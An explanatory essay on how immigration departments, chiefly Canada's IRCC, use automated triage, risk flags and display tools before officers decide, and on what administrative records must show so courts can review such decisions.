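# Officials in, on and out of the loop: why administrative records must show what automation did before the decision

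## What does it mean for an official to be in, on or out of the loop?

Governments increasingly use software to process applications for visas, welfare benefits and asylum. A program may sort an application, attach a warning to it, summarise it or settle part of it. An official then signs the decision, though in some systems no official does. Lawyers and computer scientists describe the official's place in this process as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The difference matters in law because a court may have to check whether the official used a public power properly, and it usually has only the file as evidence of what the official did.

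One Canadian case shows the difficulty. In February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French scientist. She had a Sorbonne doctorate in the immunology of ageing and worked at McMaster University as a research fellow and guest teacher, according to Powell (2026), a lawyer writing in a Jamaican newspaper. The department refused her over her job duties, which it described as including wiring control circuits and building robot panels, according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which relays a Toronto Star report. The refusal came with a disclaimer that an officer had verified everything generated by AI and that nobody had used generative AI to make or recommend the decision. Adé's lawyer said he "would love to see what the officer saw".

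Anyone in Adé's place would ask who or what decided this. Taken at face value, the disclaimer means that an officer did, after checking some generated text, but it is unclear from the disclaimer what the officer checked the text against. Her lawyer believes the wrong duties came from the software. If so, an officer who compared the text with her employment letters could hardly have missed the robot panels, but one who checked only that it read like a job description might well have.

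### The legal terms

The refusal was an administrative decision, meaning a determination that a public body makes under statutory powers and that affects somebody's rights, interests or privileges. Because of that last condition, much of what public bodies do can't be challenged in court. In *Accountable Automated Decision-making*, a May 2023 post on his blog Administrative Law Matters, the administrative law scholar Paul Daly gives the example of a regulator that opens a file on a suspect. The regulator owes the suspect no enforceable duty of fairness until it takes concrete steps towards a sanction. A judge may see much of what software does to a case, such as moving it to a slower queue, as the same kind of preliminary step.

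The officer is the public official whom the law empowers to make the decision, or who signs it. Officers often have discretion, meaning the law lets them choose between more than one lawful outcome. *Fair Process* (Tao, 2025), a thesis by a Canadian immigration lawyer, opens with a fictional couple based on published cases and his own practice. The husband, Wang, applies to visit his wife in Canada, and an officer refuses because his tie to her seems too strong for him to go home afterwards. Wang reapplies with proof that he cares for elderly parents in China. A program can check whether he has paid the fee, but two conscientious officers could disagree about how much his care for his parents weighs against his tie to his wife.

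Judicial review is a court's check on whether a public decision was lawful. In Canadian immigration cases, the Federal Court asks whether the decision was reasonable and the procedure fair, so a judge may uphold a refusal that he or she would not have made. It is an open question, among judges too, how well judicial review works when decisions involve automation. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, lectured on how it is and is not yet suited to dealing with automation.

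The court works from the administrative record, the material that was before the decision-maker at the time. In Canadian immigration cases this is the certified tribunal record. It includes the reasons, which are the officer's stated justification for the outcome. IRCC announced in *Explaining application refusals* (2025) that it now encloses the officer's decision notes with some refusal letters to explain the refusal better. Such notes can be full and honest and still leave out how the decision came about. In Adé's case the reason was a problem with her job duties, and an officer can write complete reasons about that without mentioning where the officer got the duties from.

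Upstream automation, Daly's term, is software that acts on a case before the officer decides it. It need not be AI. Sales reserves the term AI for "self-directed and self-adaptive computer activity", while Tao describes government systems that follow fixed rules of the form "if this, then that", and argues that their simplicity does not make them harmless. The type of technology makes no difference to the official's place in the loop, since a three-line rule that approves applications by itself excludes the officer as thoroughly as a neural network would. Tao takes his definition of an automated decision-making system from the legal scholar Teresa Scassa, and Canada's federal directive defines such systems in nearly the same words, as technology that "assists or replaces" human judgment. The official term is less helpful here because it covers both tools that help an officer decide and tools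 that decide in the officer's place.

### Daly's three positions

In 2019, Daly's *Artificial Administration* described government bodies that "replace or displace human decision-makers with information technology". Tao quotes three positions for humans from Daly's work under that title. When humans are out of the loop, machines do all the work. When humans are on the loop, machines do all the work "unless the human decides to intervene". When humans are in the loop, they make the final decision, "perhaps informed by information from the machine".

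The terms are older than their use in public administration and have a long history in the debate on autonomous weapons. In that debate, the lawfulness of using force can depend on whether a soldier must order each strike, can call one off, or can do neither.

In an office, the quickest way to tell the positions apart is to imagine that the officer does nothing at all.

| Position | If the officer does nothing | If the officer disagrees with the machine |
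|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No decision issues and the case waits | The officer decides otherwise |
| On the loop | The machine's decision takes effect | The officer can stop or change it before it takes effect |
| Out of the loop | The machine's decision takes effect | Somebody has to reopen the case afterwards |

Canadian immigration law seems broad enough to allow an official to be in, on or out of the loop. Since 2015, section 186.1 of the Immigration and Refugee Protection Act has let the minister use an automated system to make a decision, and an officer use one to make a decision or proceed with an examination. A person who is refused therefore cannot tell from the statute which arrangement produced the refusal. Tao notes that nobody has yet litigated whether section 186.1 covers the machine-learning tools that the department built later.

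### Gates and switches

Daly's wording leaves some room to argue over whether an officer who clicks "approve" on every file can be said to "make the final decision". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, try to remove this doubt by defining the terms by the human's causal role. They define a human as in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default without the human, who can still step in to prevent, modify or override one.

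Baum and Laux set this against a well-known scale that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which ranks automation by how much authority the machine has. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. Baum and Laux argue that this changes the human's role in kind, although the levels are only one step apart on the scale and may feel much alike to the officer. An applicant would understandably agree. If an officer falls ill with forty files open, forty people wait under the approval rule, whereas under the veto rule their letters go out once the time limit passes.

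Yet if the officer agreed with the machine, the file will contain an outcome and an officer's name under either rule. The rules differ in what would have happened if the officer had not agreed, and a reader can't tell that without knowing how the department set up the system.

The general rule also doesn't settle what happened in a particular case. Baum and Laux point out that when an officer on the loop steps in, the officer becomes causally necessary to that result. An officer using the same veto system can therefore change one person's outcome and only watch another's. Baum and Laux hold that attentive non-intervention still certifies the output, since the officer would have stopped a defective one, but it leaves the output exactly as the machine produced it.

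Mandatory sign-off that has become routine is the awkward case for the taxonomy. An officer must approve each file before anything issues, but does so in a few seconds without thinking. Baum and Laux count this officer as in the loop because the process cannot continue without the endorsement, "however routine". If silence counted as approval, the same inattentive officer would be on the loop.

Baum and Laux separate a human's position in the chain of causes from how well the human does the job. Their categories describe only the position, so an officer who rubber-stamps decisions without thinking is still in the loop. This distinction is their answer to the objection that such a broad definition is of little use because people want a human in the loop to think. They reserve the term "overseer" for someone whom an organisation has systematically prepared, and placed in a position, to monitor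 the system consciously and intervene to reduce its risks. The rubber-stamping officer does not meet that standard, and an alert colleague with a veto may protect applicants better.

For the purposes of a file this seems the right way round. Whether the system demanded a sign-off is a fact about its design, which somebody can look up years later. Whether the officer was thinking at the time is much harder to establish, and a definition that ran the two together would make the easy fact as uncertain as the hard one. The price is that "in the loop", so defined, amounts to very little praise. (Courts and data protection authorities ask for more than a bare sign-off before they treat a decision as a human one, under tests that differ between legal systems.)

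### Before the letter goes out, or after

An official's ability to correct a machine helps an applicant most before the decision takes effect. Baum and Laux divide on-the-loop roles by timing. A synchronous overseer can step in before an output takes effect. An asynchronous overseer reviews daily logs or weekly audits and corrects the system's future behaviour. An anticipatory overseer sets limits on what the system may do, observes how it behaves, and revises those limits.

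An official's role is synchronous if he or she can stop a decision before it takes effect, even if the review happens hours after the program has run. Suppose a benefits office's program settles claims overnight. If the office holds the letters until an officer has checked the list at noon, the officer's role is synchronous because he or she can still withhold a letter. If the letters go out at midnight and a team samples them on Friday, the team can fix the program and perhaps persuade someone to reopen a claim, but by Tuesday morning the claimant already has a decision that no human could have stopped.

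The two vocabularies differ here in a way that could mislead a court. Baum and Laux would call the Friday team on the loop, because it corrects the process. In the sense of the table above, which follows the individual decision, everybody was out of the loop in the Tuesday claimant's case. Baum and Laux would not dispute the substance, because on their account only synchronous intervention can make a human necessary to a given decision. Judicial review mostly concerns individual decisions, so the table's narrower usage suits it better. A department that describes its staff as "on the loop" without stating when they could act leaves out what matters to the person concerned, which is whether anyone could have intervened before the decision.

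### Judging beside the machine or through it

Even if the file shows that an officer could approve or block the decision before it took effect, the officer's own judgment may not have shaped the result. Baum and Laux also distinguish between judgments that the human forms separately from the machine, which they call complementary, and judgments formed through it, which they call hybrid. They treat this as a second dimension, independent of causal position.

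Their example of the complementary kind is a judge who receives a score for an offender's risk of reoffending and weighs it alongside legal argument and impressions of the case. Their example of the hybrid kind is a surgeon who operates through an augmented-reality display that marks tissue boundaries the surgeon could not otherwise see. Both are in the loop because no sentence is passed and no incision is made without them. The same distinction applies to people on the loop. A warehouse operator who watches a fleet of robots and intervenes based on their own understanding of logistics is complementary. A clinician who has spent years with an early-warning system in intensive care is hybrid, having absorbed the system's way of assessing danger and using it even when deciding whether to overrule the system.

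Baum and Laux sort cases by asking whether the human could in principle have formed the same judgment by independent means, and they allow that the answer comes in degrees. The weakness of this test is that an officer who relies on a machine's summary and never opens the original documents would pass as an independent judge if the documents were one click away, because the officer could have read them. Baum and Laux also describe hybrid judgment more loosely, as judgment that depends on the machine's representations. Under that description, the same officer's judgment is hybrid. The looser description is the better guide for a reviewing court, which needs to know what the officer read more than what the officer could have read.

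Even the judge with the risk score may be less independent than the example suggests. Baum and Laux cite Green and Chen, who found that such scores can change, and sometimes worsen, the decisions of people who formally have the final say.

Software can also influence an officer without showing a score or a recommendation. Writing on Administrative Law Matters, Daly gives the example of Canada's temporary visa system, in which software sorts applications by complexity and approves the eligibility of the simple ones, leaving the rest to officers. He suggests that officers may learn over time what the simple files look like and come to scrutinise the others more closely than before, "with their priors favouring close analysis at the least and potentially even rejection", even though nothing in the sorting obviously biases them against those files. He has no measurements to show that this happens.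 If it does, the software could influence a decision solely by determining which files reach the officer, even when the officer reads every page and decides the case personally.

Officers can also influence the automation. Tao reports that some of the Canadian sorting systems run on rules that officers wrote. When such a rule settles a point by itself, no officer is in the loop for that applicant, but the rule still applies a standard that a person chose in advance for a whole class of people. Whether an officer may lawfully exercise discretion for a whole class at once is a separate question.

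### One file, several positions

Most cases involve several decisions, although the examples so far have treated each case as having only one. A person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another, so their position has to be described task by task. Baum and Laux illustrate this with a self-driving car that asks its driver to confirm each lane change, reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routing. The driver cannot intervene in emergency braking as it happens, though someone may be able to adjust the brakes' sensitivity beforehand.

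An officer can be in, on and out of the loop at different steps of the same case. In a hypothetical visa application, software assigns the file to a stream for complicated cases, and no one reviews the assignment before it takes effect. The officer is out of the loop for that step. Software then attaches a warning because the applicant's employer resembles others that have caused trouble. The officer is on the loop here, because the warning stays unless an officer removes it. Finally, the officer reads the file and refuses the application, and is in the loop for that decision.

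Whether a human or a machine made the decision therefore depends largely on which stage of the process is meant. If a case goes wrong when software sorts it and an officer later refuses it, the department can truthfully say that a human made the decision, while the applicant can truthfully say that a machine made the one that counted. IRCC's public statements show how easily the meaning of "decision" can shift. In New Canadian Media's *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada's immigration fraud battle*, the department said that its tools for sorting applications and generating summaries make no immigration decisions, and that trained officers make the final decisions after a full human review. In an earlier notice, which Tao quotes, it wrote that some of its tools do make decisions in routine cases "to approve all or part of the application". The two statements may concern different tools. If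 they concern the same tools, they agree only if "decision" refers to the whole application in one statement and to a stage of it in the other.

Automated stages also accumulate over time. Tao counts at least seven uses of automated systems in his fictional couple's dealings with Canada, from the sorting of Wang's first visa application to a phone app that tracks him after his release from detention. However, when Wang goes to court, he challenges a single final decision made by a human.

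An officer who holds two positions at once can run into difficulty. An officer who must approve each file for the work to get done is what Baum and Laux call an "actor" within the process, but may also have to notice when the machine goes wrong. As remedies, they propose placing a second overseer elsewhere in the organisation to look at patterns across many cases, and designing the system to show when the officer disagrees with an independent benchmark.

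### What the label leaves out

Governments nevertheless prefer the phrase "human in the loop". In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a trap that policymakers fall into when they respond to worries about an algorithm by simply adding a person to the process. That person may be there to catch errors, but may also, as Tao reads their argument, be a stand-in for accountability who answers for the outcome regardless of their part in it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) raises the same worry from the perspective of system design. It argues that these arrangements involve many technical choices and often fail for reasons outside the human's control, and that the law risks making a scapegoat of the last person in the process.

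Tao finds little in the Canadian material to fill the gap. IRCC has published a spectrum of ways people and AI may share a decision, but it specifies very little about what its officers do at each point or how it trains them. Outside reviewers have repeatedly asked what role officers play in relation to the department's tools.

Daly concludes that the administrative record must describe the relation between the human and the machine in sufficient detail, including whether the human was in, on or out of the loop. Judging by the taxonomy, that is a minimum, because a court would also need to know at which stage the officer held that position, whether the officer could still act before the decision took effect, and what the officer looked at. If IRCC's disclaimer is accurate, an officer was in the loop when the department refused Kémy Adé, but a judge who knew only that would not know whether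 the officer had opened her employment letters.

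## What can automation do to a case before an officer sees it?

By the time an officer at IRCC opens an application, software may have assigned it to a queue, compared it with past fraud cases and approved part of it. Other software lays out the contents and, if the officer decides to refuse, suggests wording for the refusal. Each step affects what the officer sees and what is left out.

IRCC is a good main example because it publishes a fair amount about its tools. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a note that prepares the minister for questions in Parliament, lists six uses of automated systems: approving eligibility, distributing files among officers, picking out files that may need verification, writing short "annotations" with basic facts about the applicant, sorting emails and assessing biometrics. IRCC's first AI strategy, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*,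 published in early 2026, reports that the department's rule-based models have assessed more than 7 million applications.

In the strategy, IRCC divides AI into three tiers. Everyday uses are low-risk administrative tasks, such as sorting applications and creating summaries, that IRCC does not consider part of decision-making. Program uses, which IRCC rates as medium-risk, inform the people who decide, for instance by spotting anomalies or flagging simple files for a quick decision. The third tier is for experiments, and IRCC has no current plans to adopt fully autonomous AI. The first two tiers are hard to separate because the visitor-visa models do both kinds of work. IRCC is also testing software that looks for signs of tampering in documents such as bank statements and academic records, and a person would investigate whatever it flags.

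### Sorting files and approving the easy ones

A visitor-visa applicant must be both eligible and admissible. To be eligible, the applicant must meet the conditions of the visa and be expected to leave Canada when it expires. An eligible applicant can still be inadmissible because of something like a criminal record or a security concern. IRCC uses models to determine whether some applicants are eligible, but an officer decides whether they are admissible.

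The first models, in 2018, handled online applications from China and India, and a third model has covered the rest of the world since January 2022. According to internal documents that Tao obtained through access-to-information requests, rules written by officers first pull out certain files, and the model then sorts the rest into three tiers. It approves eligibility for the files in Tier 1, where IRCC's threshold is a 99% approval rate. In the China model, IRCC built Tier 3 around a refusal rate of 40%. Files that fit neither tier go into Tier 2.

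IRCC describes this as sorting by complexity. But if Tao has read the documents correctly, Tier 3 in the China model also amounts to a forecast that officers will refuse a large share of the files in it. That forecast is less neutral information about an applicant than the complexity of the file.

The rules come from a decision tree, which a learning algorithm builds from about three years of past decisions. At each fork, an application takes one of two branches, depending on a fact in the application. Each application reaches exactly one end point, which stands for approval or refusal. For China, this produced 5 rules for Tier 1 and 159 for the other two tiers. Canada's National Research Council reviewed the method and recommended experimenting with more complex models, such as neural networks. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) report in *Is This Not Enough?*, a study of the visitor-visa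 system, that IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

A decision tree built from past decisions can also reproduce their flaws, as Bellissimo Law Group, a Canadian immigration firm, warned Parliament. IRCC's lawyers, policy staff, officers and data analysts review the rules before use, but the department keeps the rules secret so that applicants can't game them.

Routine applicants include people whom Canada has approved to visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). The department found that the system let it assess the eligibility of routine files 87% faster. The officer receives such a file with eligibility already approved, checks for security and criminal concerns, and makes the final decision. The officer can overturn the tool's approval at this point, as IRCC explains in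 *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. The officer is therefore on the loop for eligibility and in the loop for the final visa decision.

Other programmes divide the work between officers and software differently. For privately sponsored refugees, software can approve the sponsor's part of a routine case, and an officer then decides the refugee's part. For some electronic travel authorisations and some applications under the emergency scheme for Ukrainians, the software also makes the final approval, with nobody in the loop, according to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*. In its strategy, IRCC promises that its AI systems "never run autonomously". These programmes are consistent with that promise only because they run on rules that officers wrote, which IRCC does not count as AI.

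An officer who gets a visitor-visa file outside Tier 1 has to assess eligibility from scratch. According to the impact assessment that Das and colleagues examined, officers do not know the sorting rules and receive no information about the system's analysis. IRCC presents this as a way to keep the officer's judgment independent. But Tao points out that an officer who has to assess eligibility can tell that the file is from Tier 2 or 3.

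IRCC sends 10% of Tier 1 files for full review, mainly as a quality check, so officers can't be certain that a file they receive failed to qualify for Tier 1, but they can still guess with high accuracy. Suppose 1,000 people apply, and officers working without the model would approve 700 of them. The model puts 300 in Tier 1, of whom officers would have approved 297, and 30 of the 300 go to officers for full review. Officers now assess eligibility in 730 files. An officer who guesses that any given file failed to qualify for Tier 1 will be right about 96% of the time. The approval rate among the files officers see has also dropped from 70% to about 59%, although the applicants are the same. If officers do come to expect problems in the files that reach them, as Daly suspects, they could learn to do so from numbers like these alone.

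### Sorting towards suspicion

The UK Home Office has a tool that helps it decide which referrals of planned marriages and civil partnerships to investigate as shams. According to the legal publisher Legal Action Group, the legal charity Public Law Project pursued freedom of information requests about the tool from 2020 to 2022.

The Home Office's equality assessment of the tool listed eight criteria but blacked out all but two, the age difference between the couple and their shared travel arrangements. After a further request and a review that took nearly eight months, the charity learned that the tool was a random forest. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, so it is much harder to follow than IRCC's single tree. The charity also learned that the Home Office still had concerns about bias in the training data. In early 2023, the Home Office disclosed that the tool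 now used six criteria, but it did not tell the charity when or why it had changed them.

The official's role also seems to have changed. The equality assessment appeared to show that staff did not manually review every "RED" referral before an investigation began. In the 2023 correspondence, the Home Office stated that such a review had been mandatory since "at least the end of 2021". Two couples with the same red rating could therefore have been handled differently, one with an official in the loop for the decision to investigate and one perhaps without. To find out which applied to them, they would need to know the procedure in force on the day, because they could not work it out from the tool's name or from marriage law.

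### Warnings

IRCC's closest equivalent is the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, which it piloted in 2020 and 2021 and launched in 2023. The tool searches old applications for patterns linked to confirmed abuse, such as forged documents, and looks for the same patterns in new ones. It covers temporary residence, which includes visitors, students and many workers.

IRCC has placed a risk assessment unit between the tool and the officer who decides the case. Staff in the unit review the tool's output and decide whether to check the application further, for example by asking a bank whether it issued a statement. The officer sees only the result of that check, according to IRCC's *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system*. IRCC calls this a two-step, "human-in-the-loop" process, and it is meant to stop officers from refusing people simply because a machine flagged them.

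This barrier is sensible and probably keeps a bare risk flag from swaying the officer, but it doesn't remove the effect of having been picked. If two applicants' employers never answer the phone and the tool points the risk unit to only one of the applicants, only that applicant's file will arrive with a note that nobody could confirm the job. The officer can't allow for this, because IRCC doesn't tell officers whether the check began with the tool. The separation is also more a policy choice than a property of the software. *WatchTower / Lighthouse / Integrity Tend Analysis Tool*, a summary of internal documents by the lawyer Meurrens, describes a prototype called Lighthouse that could be used to support frontline decision-makers.

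Risk indicators also reach officers through Chinook, the department's spreadsheet tool, where officers in the field can enter a warning to alert colleagues to a trend or a factor of concern. They can also enter keywords that help an applicant, such as "wedding", so that someone deals with the file in time. If a file has no indicators or keywords, "N/A" appears in its electronic notes, according to IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024).

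It is less clear how separate the two routes are. IRCC says that experienced officers write the indicators and that Chinook creates none. The Federal Court (2024) said in *Mehrara* that approved indicators could originate in patterns found by the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool, though it also noted evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias process between the two. The officer in that case testified that she did not know what the risk indicators in Chinook were.

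Immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that she has seen risk-indicator language only a handful of times in thousands of refusal files (*Canada says a human always decides your visa*). Indicators may be rare, or they may seldom be recorded in the notes. IRCC does not track their use across the department, so its statistics can't show which explanation is right.

### Chinook: the display and the stock refusal

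Chinook, which IRCC introduced in 2018, is built in Microsoft Excel. The department's official case system, the Global Case Management System (GCMS), spreads an application over many screens, which load slowly in offices with poor internet connections. Chinook copies the information into a spreadsheet so that the officer can read it in one place. Its Module 3 displays facts such as age and marital status in columns, and the officer can open the applicant's documents alongside them. Module 4 supplies ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt.

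IRCC insists that Chinook is not AI and makes no decisions or recommendations. Chinook does seem not to be AI, but it shows annotations from "advanced analytics or other automated tools", as IRCC acknowledges in *Processing aids*. An annotation might show that the applicant is a minor or has another application open. The spreadsheet also holds any risk indicators and the officer's working notes, which the user manual compares to post-it notes. IRCC deletes this material daily, and applicants have gone to court over the deleted material.

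Officers can still open every document, but somebody chose the display's columns in advance, and a fact with no column takes an extra step to find. For example, a cell can hold a bank balance but not a letter explaining why the balance fell last spring. Meurrens, in *Chinook*, quotes an affidavit that IRCC filed in court, which says that a message warns officers entering Chinook that it "does not replace reviewing documents". The department evidently foresaw that officers might be tempted to rely on the display alone.

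In December 2020, IRCC measured Chinook's performance in a sample of its offices abroad and found that efficiency rose by 18–30%. It also reports that processing volumes rose by up to 35%, depending on the office. If the first figure means files per hour, the time spent on each file fell by roughly 15–23%. IRCC says Chinook reduces delays from slow systems and shortens the review time per application, but denies that reviews have become less thorough. An applicant loses nothing if the officer spends less time waiting for screens to load, but may lose a good deal if the officer opens fewer documents. The efficiency figure doesn't separate these effects, so it is decent evidence that Chinook is fast but doesn't show whether officers read as much as before.

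According to the same opening message, the ready-made refusals in Module 4 are also meant to help with "general bona fide refusals", and officers should write an individual note if the text does not match their reasons. IRCC then keeps the officer's decision and refusal reasons in GCMS. Unlike the officer, a reader of the refusal can only guess which words were ready-made.

Tao acknowledges that stock wording existed before Chinook, though he believes that officers used to add at least some notes specific to the case. A stock sentence also doesn't prove that nobody thought about the application, since many people fail on the same legal ground and a department has good reason to describe that ground consistently. The worry is that an officer with a vague doubt can pick a finished reason that sounds right from a menu, whereas a blank box would have required the officer to work out what the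 doubt was. It would be useful to know how often officers edit the text, but readers can't tell this from the final wording alone.

### Does sorting already judge the applicant?

IRCC's defence is that its tools can approve applications but cannot refuse them or recommend that an officer do so. Officers make every refusal and remain accountable for the outcome. IRCC says that sorting gets files to officers with the right expertise "without influencing their decisions", and officers approve most of the visitor record applications that the software does not class as routine. (A visitor record lets somebody already in Canada stay longer.) The department also trains officers not to treat the lack of an automatic approval as a reason to refuse.

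The asymmetry is worth having because it gives officers a chance to catch errors that they would miss if IRCC let the system refuse people by itself. The training is also a reasonable precaution, although it suggests that IRCC thinks officers might otherwise draw the wrong conclusion.

In *Drawing the Line*, immigration lawyer Mario Bellissimo (2026) argues that the defence draws the line in the wrong place. He writes that risk indicators, sorting systems, summaries and refusal templates "structure how information is presented, filtered, and synthesized", so they can influence how a decision is reached even when a human signs it. He welcomes the 2026 strategy's tiers as an implicit admission that some tools influence the setting in which officers decide. He would judge any tool, AI or not, by whether it affects an officer's reasoning.

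Sorting can affect the outcome of a case by influencing how closely an officer examines it. The analytics in the original China pilot were meant to "triage files that are more complex for a more thorough review", according to the *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* by Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). Suppose two applicants have the same unexplained deposit in their bank accounts. One has visited Canada before and is placed in Tier 1, where the software approves her eligibility and an officer checks only for security and criminal problems. The other is a first-time visitor, and an officer goes through his statements, finds the deposit and refuses him. The software didn't refuse him, but he might have received his visa if it had placed him in Tier 1. His file also reached the officer already marked, in effect, as one that needed a closer look.

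Sorting can affect decisions even if there are good reasons for it. If the sorting works as IRCC intends, it changes which weaknesses officers find. The argument for sorting still seems good, because officers can't examine every bank statement with equal care, and a previous visit to Canada is a better reason to trust an applicant than a random draw. People also sorted files before software did, probably less consistently.

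No one knows how often the sorting changes the outcome. New Canadian Media reports that no independent review has examined whether the sorting system produces uneven results. Das and colleagues collected posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration and found applicants guessing at bank balances and asking whether a US visa would speed things up. These posts are good evidence that applicants can't see how the system treats them, but they can't show whether it treats similar cases differently. Das and colleagues also argue that the gains in speed go to people who were already low-risk, while complex cases keep waiting. Those gains may be smaller than IRCC's 87% suggests, since that figure covers only the eligibility step. Tao cites a 2023 audit of spousal applications that seemed to find only a minor difference in total processing time between files with and without automated eligibility.

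### An invented visa file

The following case is invented, including the details of the software. Most of its steps follow IRCC's tools. The main exception is the third stage, where the software settles a single point, whereas IRCC's visitor-visa models either approve eligibility as a whole or leave it undecided.

Rosa Quispe, a 54-year-old widow, is the bookkeeper for a hardware wholesaler in Arequipa, Peru. In March 2026 she applies for a visa to spend five weeks with her daughter in Halifax. She has never been to Canada. Her application includes bank statements, the deed to her house, her daughter's invitation and a letter from the wholesaler confirming that she has worked there for eleven years and has leave for the trip. The wholesaler rents its office in a building with a dozen other firms, one of which supplied forged job letters to three earlier applicants.

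| Stage | What the software does | What the officer receives | What the officer does not see | The officer's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sorting | Puts the file in the non-routine stream because Quispe has no earlier Canadian visa | A file for full review | The rule that sent it there | Out of the loop |
| 2. Risk indicator | Attaches "check employment" because the employer's address matches the forged letters | The warning | The forged letters, and the fact that they came from another firm | On the loop: the warning stays unless the officer removes it |
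| 3. Settling a point | Marks her funds as sufficient, using the amounts on her form | A tick beside "funds" | The calculation | On the loop: the tick stands unless the officer reopens the point |
| 4. Display | Shows her age, marital status, occupation, travel history, the tick and the warning in one row | The row, with her documents a click away | The employer's letter, unless the officer opens it | Out of the loop for the choice of columns, but free to open any document |
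| 5. Refusal wording | Offers a stock paragraph about weak ties through work once the officer selects "refuse" | Text that the officer can edit or replace | Nothing that bears on the wording | In the loop: no refusal issues without the officer |

The officer selects "refuse", keeps the stock paragraph unchanged, and signs. Quispe's refusal letter states that her employment does not give her strong enough ties to Peru. She would have received the same letter whether the officer opened the wholesaler's letter, weighed her eleven years there and still doubted that she would go home, or saw "check employment" in the row and read no further.

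## What must a court be able to see to check that a decision was lawful?

A judge might have to treat Rosa Quispe's two possible refusals differently, although they look the same on paper. The officer who weighed her documents probably used the discretion lawfully, while the one who stopped at the warning may not have used it at all. The judge can't tell which happened unless the file shows what the officer did.

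On judicial review, as Sales told a conference of British government lawyers in November 2025, the court asks whether the process went wrong, whether the official kept within the legal limits of the power, and whether a reasonable official could have reached that outcome. Canadian courts put particular weight on the justification. Under *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court of Canada's leading decision from 2019, where the law requires reasons, the decision-maker's own reasons have to justify the outcome, and it is not enough that somebody else could justify it. A judge reviewing Quispe's case has to work out what the officer did with her documents, rather than decide afresh whether she is likely to return to Arequipa, and so depends on the records the department kept.

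Justice David Stratas (2016) warned in *Lukács v. Canadian Transportation Agency* that an inadequate record "can immunize the administrative decision-maker from review on certain grounds". Such a record still leaves some challenges open. Which ones it blocks depends on what fact the court must check for each ground of review.

### The grounds and the facts behind them

English lawyers usually list the grounds separately. Canadian courts treat most of them as ways a decision can be unreasonable, and fairness and bias as questions of procedure, but they need much the same facts as English courts.

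| Ground | The fact about officer and machine | What the judge would need to know in Quispe's case |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and delegation | Who decided, and whether the law empowers them to | Whether the officer reached the refusal or only signed it |
| Fettering | Whether the officer could depart from the output, and considered doing so | Whether the officer could clear the warning, and thought about it |
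| Relevant and irrelevant considerations | What the tool used and what it left out | That the warning came from a shared address, and that another firm supplied the forged letters |
| Evidence | Whether the officer saw the source or a digest of it | Whether the officer opened the wholesaler's letter |
| Fairness | Whether the person could answer an adverse flag | Whether anybody told her about the warning before refusing her |
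| Bias | Whether the tool, or the officer's use of it, prejudges cases or disfavours a group | How officers decide similar files with and without such a warning |

Where a statute names a decision-maker, that person can't hand the decision to somebody else. English law relaxes this rule for ministers, whose officials may act for them under the *Carltona* doctrine, from a 1943 case. Sales warns against assuming that the doctrine covers a program, or that a power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to software. He expects little trouble where AI helps "an active human decision-taker" and more where no human takes part in individual cases. In Canada, section 186.1 settles much of the argument about whether a system may decide, but a court may still have to establish whether a system made a particular decision. *Struggling to Combat the Code* (2025), a post on the Australian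 public law blog AUSPUBLAW, lists as an open question whether an administrative decision requires human thought.

An officer can also keep the power to decide and fail to use it. In *Lavender*, an English case from 1970, the housing minister refused a company permission to extract gravel from farmland because his policy was to refuse such applications whenever the agriculture minister objected. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect let his colleague decide. If officers refuse whenever "check employment" appears, they are in much the same way letting whoever wrote the rule behind the warning decide.

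Courts don't object to officials using policies or advice, provided the officials remain willing to listen. Sales thinks automation could be lawful where the human can show that they exercised meaningful oversight, had the authority and competence to change the decision, and considered all the relevant data. A department can prove the officer's authority from a manual, but to prove that the officer considered all the relevant data about Quispe, it needs evidence about Quispe's file. A signature is very weak evidence that the officer considered it all. Sales also suggests that the rule against fettering may confine AI to helping officials, for example through triage that raises "red flags" for a human to examine. But a red flag could itself close an officer's mind, so this limit may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds.

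An official breaks the rule on considerations by ignoring something the statute requires them to weigh or by relying on something it excludes. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, describe several ways a tool can lead an official to do this. A design error may leave a relevant factor out of a risk score, so that an official who relies on the score omits the factor too. The score may include a factor that is irrelevant or doesn't exist. It may be correct but cover only part of the question, while the official treats it as the whole answer. Or the official may use it for a decision that its designers never meant it to support. To tell these errors apart, a judge would need to know what went into the score and what it was for.

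Sales would have courts ask whether the human considered how the inputs relate to the purpose of the decision, how accurate the system is in live use, how much weight to give factors outside the algorithm, and how uncertain the link between inputs and prediction is. An IRCC officer couldn't consider these things for the sorting of visitor visa applications, because the department keeps the sorting rules from officers. IRCC could reply that officers have nothing to assess because they don't rely on the sorting, but it would need evidence to support that claim.

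English law requires a decision-maker to take reasonable steps to find out the relevant information, a duty named after the 1977 *Tameside* case. Kazim and Tomlinson argue that an officer who relies too heavily on an automated prompt may breach it. Ministers constantly make decisions based on civil servants' summaries, and courts accept this as lawful if the summary contains what the minister has to consider. To check that, a judge must compare the summary with its source, but IRCC deletes Chinook's working spreadsheet every day.

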